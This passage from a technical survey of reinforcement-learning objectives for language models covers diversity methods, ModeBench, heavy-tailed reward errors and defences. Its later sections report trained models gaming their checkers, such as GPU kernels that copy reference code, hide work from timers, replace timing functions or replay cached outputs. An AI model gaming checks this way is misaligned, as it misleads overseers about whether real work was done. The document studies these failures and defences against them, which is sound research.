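DRA-GRPO makes A less likely even though A is correct, because it lowers A's reward before subtracting the mean. DARLING can do the same when A is even more common. The uniqueness-aware method and UCPO adjust the advantage after subtracting the mean, so they never penalize a correct answer for being common. But the uniqueness-aware weight also shrinks the penalty on each copy of a common mistake, which UCPO avoids.

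These methods favour rare answers among those that pass the same check, regardless of how much each is worth, whereas exponential weighting and best-of-k favour high rewards. If every positive reward in the four-outcome example counted as a pass, the target policy under UCPO would produce A, B and D with probability one third each. The mean of the original rewards would then be 4.0, compared with 10 for a policy that always produces D.

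### Results for uniqueness and uniformity

Hu and colleagues summarise each model by the average height of its pass@k curve. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, with k from 1 to 64, this average was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 with the uniqueness weights. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, the figures were 0.112, 0.112 and 0.138. When the range of k extended to 256, however, the untrained model and the one trained with uniqueness weights both scored 0.291 on that benchmark. The method also needs a capable judge during training, which for this 7-billion-parameter model had 72 billion parameters.

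Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on five mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives average pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, and the middle column is a method that adds an entropy term to the advantage:

| Model | GRPO | Entropy in the advantage | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 40.1 / 75.5 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
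| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 each time, and only the smallest model lost much pass@1. For the two larger models, it beat the entropy method by at most a percentage point at pass@64 and by a wider margin at pass@1. Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that appear in no other correct answer to the same problem. This share was 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO. It is better evidence of diversity than pass@k, but two answers can contain different expressions and still use the same method.

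UCPO's analysis of collapse treats each y as a whole strategy, but the weights in its update use the probability of the exact text. If two correct answers of 500 tokens differ by 2% in average token probability, one is about 20,000 times as likely as the other, and the raw formula would give the rarer one nearly all of the share λ. Dividing evenly over texts would also favour methods that the model can word in many ways, which is a problem MARA has too.

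### Where the entropy goes

Better measurement is needed to tell whether such methods keep different solutions or merely different wordings. Yu and colleagues, who found that average token entropy falls partly because models make fewer mistakes, built a diagnostic on this point called reward-conditioned entropy allocation. It splits the entropy of a policy's outputs into three parts:

H = H(success or failure) + p · H(successes) + (1 − p) · H(failures)

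where p is the probability of success. If A, B and D count as successes in the four-outcome example, the starting entropy of 0.93 consists of 0.30 for whether the policy succeeds and 0.63 for variety among successes. C is the only failure, so the last part is zero. The diagnostic then splits the variety among successes again, into the choice of method and the different ways of writing out the same method.

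Yu and colleagues followed 200 fixed prompts through their training runs on the two Qwen2.5 models, and people checked the sorting of solutions into methods. The table shows the larger model, where modes kept is the effective number of modes as a share of the untrained model's. It leaves out one method whose training broke down:

| Method | Modes kept | Pass@64 | Accuracy with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
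| EP-GRPO | 96.2% | 94.8% | 73.2% |
| KL-Cov | 92.3% | 94.0% | 68.6% |
| GRPO | 89.6% | 93.0% | 71.8% |
| DAPO | 88.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% |
| GTPO | 85.9% | 89.6% | 71.0% |

Methods that kept more modes always had a higher pass@64, though each method had only one run. Accuracy did not follow the same order, since DAPO was the most accurate but kept fewer modes than GRPO. For the smaller model, the share of modes kept ranged from 83.7% to 99.9%.

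Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the accuracy of the larger model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% because its answers had begun to reach the length limit and almost never gave a final result in the required form. Monitoring entropy alone would not have identified this cause.

### ModeBench

Sorting solutions by method usually requires a judge, and judges make mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of problems for which a program can check whether an answer is correct and identify which solution it is. Its five domains are graph colouring, the number game Countdown, Python code, algebra, and planning under constraints with a list of ingredients. Each domain has five difficulty levels, each with 384 training and 128 test problems.

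The benchmark measures variety by the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ:

1 − Σ q(z)²

where q(z) is the share of correct answers that use solution z. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same solution and 0.75 if it spreads evenly over four. Unlike a count of distinct correct answers, it does not rise automatically with accuracy.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the first three levels. The models answered 99.1% of the problems correctly, but their variety scores were very low, averaging 0.232. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.570 for variety, although it answered only 27.3% of the problems correctly.

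Drawing more samples added little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs eight times each without error, but produced only 1.16 different colourings per graph on average. In the Python domain, where problems have several hundred valid results on average, 512 samples contained between one and four of them.

These tests don't compare a model with an earlier version of itself, so showing that reinforcement learning caused the concentration requires other evidence, which training runs on open models can provide. After training with GRPO, MaxRL or Dr. GRPO (a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation), the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was less varied in 14 of 15 combinations of method and domain. In Python, the number of test problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 before training to as low as 22 after Dr. GRPO.

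### Replaying one example of each solution

d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy, mode replay, keeps a small store of correct answers for every training problem. When the model finds a new solution, the method saves one copy of it, and later copies of the same solution change nothing. Training then adds a loss over the store B:

L = −(1/|B|) Σ ln π(e) / |e|

The sum is over the stored answers e, and |e| is the length of e in tokens. The policy trains equally on each stored solution, whether it found that solution once or a thousand times. As when Li, Galhotra and Cardie replay stored answers, the policy can relearn a solution that it no longer samples.

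Adding replay to Dr. GRPO or MaxRL raised both average pass@8 and average variety for three small models. For the smallest model, it raised both at each of the first three difficulty levels. With the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, MaxRL with replay had 90% higher pass@8 than Dr. GRPO and 1.9 times as many effective modes. Other methods, including UCPO, brought gains only in isolated domains.

Replay also adds an update on up to 16 stored successes each time a problem comes up in training, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from more practice on correct answers. In support of this, a version that practised solutions in proportion to how often the policy found them was just as accurate on average across the domains, although practising the solutions equally preserved more variety.

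Another test changed the problems after the model had given eight answers, for example by removing a colour or an ingredient. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked. A KL penalty can also preserve variety, and it did better than replay in Python and the ingredient problems because the starting model was already varied there. But averaged over the three domains where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the starting model's variety, the penalty lowered accuracy more than replay did for the same variety. Replay can keep only answers that sampling has found.

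Keeping one example of each kind is an old idea. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, the designer chooses a few features that define kinds of solution, such as a robot's height and weight. The search randomly alters stored solutions and keeps the best one it has found of each kind in an archive. A new solution competes only with the stored solution of its own kind, so if A, B and D are different kinds, finding D does not displace A or B. MAP-Elites belongs to a family of methods called quality-diversity search. It keeps its variety in the archive, whereas mode replay uses the archive to keep the policy itself varied.

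### Objections to diversity bonuses

GX-Chen and colleagues object that a diversity factor can rank a varied but poor policy above a better one. If DARLING's distance is 0 for identical outcomes and 1 for all others, a policy's average score is

Σ π(y) R(y) (1 − π(y))

A policy that always produces A scores 0 because its answers are all alike. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and the failure C scores 0.25, although it is right only half as often.

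Polychromic objectives can favour a policy that sometimes fails over one that always succeeds. Suppose there are two kinds of correct answer and one kind of failure, and the objective scores sets of four answers and measures diversity by the average distance between pairs. The policy that scores best then fails about 9% of the time, because an occasional failure makes the sets more varied.

GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that DARLING's usual update is not the gradient of its average score, because it ignores that each additional A makes the other As less distinctive. In the four-outcome example, with each outcome as its own kind, maximising the score exactly would give D only 48% of the probability and A and B 26% each. The usual update settles where R(y)(1 − π(y)) is the same for all three, which gives D 90.5% and A and B 4.8% each. Here the error in the gradient gives more probability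 to D, the highest-reward outcome, so the objection to DARLING's ranking applies more strongly to the formula than to the algorithm people run. Polychromic PPO does not get this benefit, because its shared advantage follows the gradient of the set's score.

The choice of distance matters just as much. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the policy learned to raise this count by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING with its classifier.

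### Random reward functions

GX-Chen and colleagues propose an objective without a diversity term. ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions) draws a reward function R at random from a distribution ρ, then scores the best of n samples under it:

J(π) = E[ max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) ) ]

The average is over both the samples and the reward functions. With only one reward function this is best-of-k, which has a deterministic optimum.

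Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions, one that pays 1 only for A and one that pays 1 only for B. If the policy produces A with probability p and B otherwise, two samples contain at least one A with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and at least one B with probability 1 − p². The objective is the average of the two:

J = ½ [1 − (1 − p)²] + ½ [1 − p²] = ½ + p(1 − p)

Always producing A scores 0.5, a 90/10 split scores 0.59, and an even split scores 0.75, the highest possible. With one sample instead of two, every value of p would score 0.5, so the objective needs both the random reward and the set of samples to favour a mix. It does not reward failures for being different, so producing A half the time and C the other half scores 0.375, less than always producing A.

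With any number of equally likely reward functions that each reward a different answer, the best policy likewise spreads evenly over those answers for every n of 2 or more. When the functions are not equally likely, the designer can set the proportions. With two functions of probability 80% and 20%, the best policy at n = 2 produces their answers 80% and 20% of the time. At n = 8 the split is about 55/45, because with more samples the first answer needs little extra probability to appear. With three or more functions, the best policy may never produce an answer that only a very unlikely function rewards.

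During training, a sample gets credit under each function for how much it improves on the best of the other samples. In a group of A, A and B, neither A gets credit, because the other A is just as good, and B gets all of it. This also rewards rarity among good answers, but as a consequence of the objective.

ROSA is closer to DARLING than the criticism suggests. If A, B and D in the four-outcome example each have their own reward function, all equally likely, with rewards of 1, 1 and 10, then ROSA's gradient at n = 2 is proportional to DARLING's usual update. The best policy again produces D 90.5% of the time, and its mean reward is 9.1 instead of 10. ROSA therefore gives up some expected reward when the good answers differ in value, but none when they are worth the same.

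GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on language models in two settings. In one, they trained models on MATH problems with four reward functions, each of which rewarded only correct answers within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. Models trained with ROSA gave answers in all four length ranges and solved as many problems as those trained the ordinary way.

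In the other setting, eight judges scored a Gemma model's answers, and only six, three or one of them had the right solution. The model was given no information about which judges were reliable. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training and two cautious methods, one that used the lowest of the eight scores and one that subtracted their standard deviation from their mean. It also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025 problems, which were not used in training.

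ROSA requires a distribution over reward functions instead of a distance. Such a distribution is sometimes available, for example when several judges disagree or users have known preferences about length. But to keep several methods of proof, the designer would need a separate reward function for each method, and so would have to decide which proofs count as the same, as with a diversity bonus. The designer also could not write a reward function for a method that nobody has thought of yet.

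## When the rare high reward is a mistake

Suppose that D's reward of 10 is an error in the reward function and D is really worth nothing. Training runs exactly as before, because it depends only on the measured reward:

| Probability of D | Measured mean reward | True mean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 5.4 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 9.1 | 0.08 |

Objectives that speed up D's rise also speed up this loss. For example, TailRL's first push on D is about a hundred times as strong as the push under expected reward, whether or not D's high reward is a mistake.

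### Why errors gather at the top

An outcome can score highly because it is good or because the reward function overrates it. Overrated outcomes are therefore more common among the top scores than among outcomes in general, even if the reward function's errors average zero.

The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, the highest score among 1,000 outcomes averages 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the true values, they would make up four fifths of the highest score on average. In both cases, choosing the highest score tends to select an outcome with above-average true value, but that value is on average lower than the score.

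The result is much worse when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. The highest of 1,000 scores then averages about 56, but the true value of that outcome averages less than 0.1. An error above 50 occurs once in 2,500 outcomes, while a true value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million, so the top-scoring outcome nearly always has a huge error.

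For this reason, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy among high-scoring answers matters more for training than its overall accuracy.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Designers often rely on a KL penalty to limit the harm from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds that level within the budget.

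The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a threshold t, raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, and lowers all other probabilities slightly to compensate. For large t, this adds at least about c to the mean reward, at a KL cost of roughly

(c/t) ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

With a heavy tail, this cost goes to zero as t grows.

Take a reward with a tail of 1/t². The reference policy exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million samples. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the mean. The divergence is

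0.001 ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 ln(0.999) ≈ 0.01 nats

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms. A higher threshold gives an even better bargain. Giving rewards above 100 million a probability of one in 100,000 adds at least 1,000 to the mean for about 0.0002 nats.

The average true value hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before in 999 samples out of 1,000. If the true value is normally distributed, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise its mean by at most 0.14 standard deviations.

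The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, it is more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing, in which case the true value could grow too. They think the failure is more likely when the trainer caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold it at a target.

A second, more reassuring theorem covers the case where the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. In that case, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if the true value and the error are both standard normal and the penalty has strength τ, each averages 1/τ under the best policy, or 10 when τ = 0.1.

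Real scoring errors probably depend on the quality of the outcome. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a scorer that is exact on very good and very bad outcomes but noisy on those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to ordinary outcomes. They state that the true value of the selected outcomes falls to 0, the average, as the threshold rises. The limit is 1 standard deviation above the average, the top of the noisy range, but raising the threshold still eventually stops improving the selected outcomes.

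### How heavy are the tails of real rewards?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on random strings of tokens, and one of them on 16,000 samples from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They also searched for strings that one of the models would wrongly score highly. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, and would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence.

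Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In one experiment, they made the tails heavier by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This kept the ranking of the answers but made extreme scores far more influential. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty. The training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

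In a second experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model by feeding it tokens directly, which can earn high scores for nonsense. The rewards became heavy-tailed under the KL penalty, and a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell. A reward model can therefore look safe on ordinary answers but still have extreme errors that training can reach.

The proposed remedy is to replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more strongly. The policy that gave rewards above 10,000 a probability of 0.001 has a divergence of 0.01 nats under KL but 4.6 nats under Rényi divergence of order 2. With Rényi divergence, the stronger model's score, or its equivalent, mostly levelled off in both experiments instead of collapsing.

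Zhang and colleagues also analyse picking the best of n samples from a fixed policy. For a broad class of heavy tails, they prove that the measured reward of the chosen sample grows no faster than a power of ln n. The measured reward therefore cannot be unlimited at a fixed n, but most of it can still be error.

### False passes under 1/p weighting

A reward of 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, so the theorem does not apply, but a checker can still pass wrong answers. Suppose a model never solves a task correctly, but 1% of its attempts pass by exploiting a loophole in the checker. MaxRL weights a task by 1/p, where p is the pass rate, so it multiplies the weight of these false passes by 100.

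The effect is smaller with a finite group of samples. Only 15% of groups of 16 samples contain a pass. If a group has exactly one pass, that pass gets an advantage of 15 under MaxRL, compared with 3.9 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO.

Weighting by 1/p shifts training towards tasks that the model rarely passes, where a loophole is more likely to be the only way to pass. Within a task, all passes get the same weight, so the weighting does not favour the loophole over honest answers. Compared with a task that the model solves half the time, the loophole task gets 50 times the weight under MaxRL and about 120 times under pass@8. If one network learns both tasks, the trick can spread from one to the other.

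Over-weighting rare success can also weaken the push towards a loophole. If the model solves a task legitimately in half its attempts and exploits a loophole in another 1%, training on pass@8 pushes it towards the loophole about a twentieth as strongly as training on expected reward. The danger of reinforcing a loophole is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't solve legitimately.

*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write GPU kernels, but its smaller models often copied the reference implementation instead. The paper suggests that when a model could not write a correct kernel, these copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, and that normalising the advantages then reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the compute-intensive ones to the standard library. They then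 gave a reward of 0 to any answer that called the library's functions.

### Loopholes that work everywhere

How far a loophole spreads depends on how many tasks it works on. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a small transformer that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, their checker accepted the correct product and a wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong.

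At the exact optimum under a KL penalty, that share would not change, because true and false passes earn the same reward, but it did change in actual training. It fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, it averaged 16% at the end of training with exact gradients, although the runs varied widely, and it rose by 66 percentage points with GRPO.

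This happens because the problems share parameters. When a wrong answer is accepted on one problem, it becomes more likely on the others, and when it is rejected, it becomes less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems where the wrong answer was accepted no longer mattered.

A strong KL penalty kept the share of false passes near its starting level. When each wrong answer could pass on only one problem, this reduced accuracy to 82% instead of 98%, because training would otherwise have removed most of those answers.

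### Exploited checkers in practice

GPU kernels provide some of the clearest evidence, because the reward is usually a speed measurement and a faulty measurement can make a kernel look far faster than it is. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 kernels produced by reinforcement learning moved work to parallel streams that the timer did not monitor, which gave a false overall speedup of 18 times. Best-of-k and exponential weighting would both favour such a kernel over one that is really 20% faster.

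In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 589 kernels submitted by AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick, used in 259 kernels, was to compute at lower precision than the task required. Another 134 replaced the timing functions, and 67 stored the correct output during the correctness test and replayed it during the speed test. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating in its own training, including kernels that the program defined but never ran.

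For discovery tasks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave zero reward to solutions that failed validity checks, and experts or contest organisers reviewed the final results of TTT-Discover. Such a review can catch a false record, but it comes too late to correct updates that a faulty reward has caused.

The same pattern appears when a checker grades written answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained to write explanations reached a measured reward of 0.940 under a flawed verifier, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its measured score kept rising to 72%.

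Not every faulty checker causes this much harm. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. A 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped at random, compared with 75.9% without errors. A model cannot learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to write a particular word, and a checker that wrongly rewarded "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%.

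In those arithmetic experiments, the damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger, multiplied by how much the trigger improved its reward. Loopholes that the model rarely found were therefore less harmful. Objectives that amplify rare successes are likely to make these loopholes more harmful.

No published experiment appears to have tested this by comparing expected reward with best-of-k, MaxRL or exponential objectives on the same exploitable checker. The closest is the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues raised scores to a high power, but it is only indirect evidence because that transform also exaggerates very low scores and changes the rewards instead of the objective.

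### Bounding the reward

The simplest defence is to limit the reward for any one outcome. Clipping rewards at 1 in the four-outcome example reduces the first push on D a hundredfold. This prevents most of the early damage if D's reward is an error, but hides most of D's value if it is a real breakthrough. Kwa and colleagues similarly point out that clipping would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to consider huge gains and losses.

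*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) squashes rewards more gently, using as the reward the estimated probability that people would prefer an answer to a reference answer. An answer that scores 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993, and one 50 points above gets almost exactly 1, so a huge overestimate adds little reward.

However, squashing keeps the ranking of outcomes, so the best of k samples stays the same. GRPO's normalisation and the adaptive β in TTT-Discover can also undo squashing, because both enlarge small gaps within a group.

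### Using several reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces errors that they do not share. In the example with two standard normal variables, error makes up half of the excess score with one reward model, a fifth with four models whose errors are independent, and a tenth with nine such models.

In practice, reward models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Error would then make up about a third of the excess, instead of the tenth expected with nine independent judges. Adding more judges would not remove a loophole that fools all of them.

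Another approach is to fine-tune a single reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, as in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). Policies trained on this model's rewards did better without a KL penalty than with one.

A more accurate judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that between steps 200 and 450, a medical model trained with a weak judge lost a quarter of its gain on an outside benchmark. With a stronger judge, the model kept improving until training ended.

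### Inspecting the highest-scoring outputs

It may be impossible to tell from rewards alone that a checker is faulty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the same record of passes and failures can occur whether correctness is rising or falling. Someone has to examine the outputs, and random samples from the starting model are of little help because they rarely contain the errors that training will amplify.

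Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling. The designer first optimises a trial model against the uncorrected judge, then samples its outputs, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. Experts label these samples, and the designer uses the labels to correct the judge before the real training begins.

The researchers tested this on clinical notes, where the judge rewarded complete documentation and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. They revised the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes and then trained a 4-billion-parameter model:

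| Source of the labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Another language model provided the labels and the quality scores, so the experiment does not show how physicians would rate the notes.

A second test used a judge that rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. Optimising for this judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the starting model left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%.

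The order in which errors are fixed also matters. In the multiplication experiments, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of false passes. Removing the wrong answer that was accepted for every problem gave higher accuracy than removing scattered wrong answers, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at another.

Fixing a judge's known errors can leave others that a model could exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training judges to reject known trick phrases prevented all eight collapses that false passes had caused. A new search then found phrases that fooled the improved judges in 9% to 31% of cases. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models.

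### Variety as a hedge

If D's high reward is an error, a policy that always produces D yields nothing of value however many samples someone draws, while a policy that produces A and D equally often can still yield A. Suppose someone draws four samples and can identify the one with the highest true value. If D's reward is correct, the mixed policy yields 9.44 on average, compared with 10 for always producing D. If D is worthless, the mixed policy yields 0.94 instead of 0. The mixed policy therefore has the higher expected value when the probability that D's reward is an error exceeds 37.5%.

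With eight samples, the mixture is better once that probability exceeds 3.4%, because the samples will almost certainly include both outcomes. But if we use the same faulty reward to select one of the samples, we will select D whenever it appears.

The scheduling experiment with GFlowNets supports this kind of hedge, because the more varied schedules did better when more realistic simulations replaced the rough estimate used in training. ROSA, proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, accounts for the uncertainty during training by using several possible reward functions. It cannot protect against errors that all of those functions share.

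Some methods for preserving variety can make false passes more common. If A and B are correct and D is a false pass, D makes up about 1% of the starting policy's passes. An objective that divides probability equally among all accepted answers would raise D's share to a third, while the optimum under a KL penalty would leave it at about 1%.
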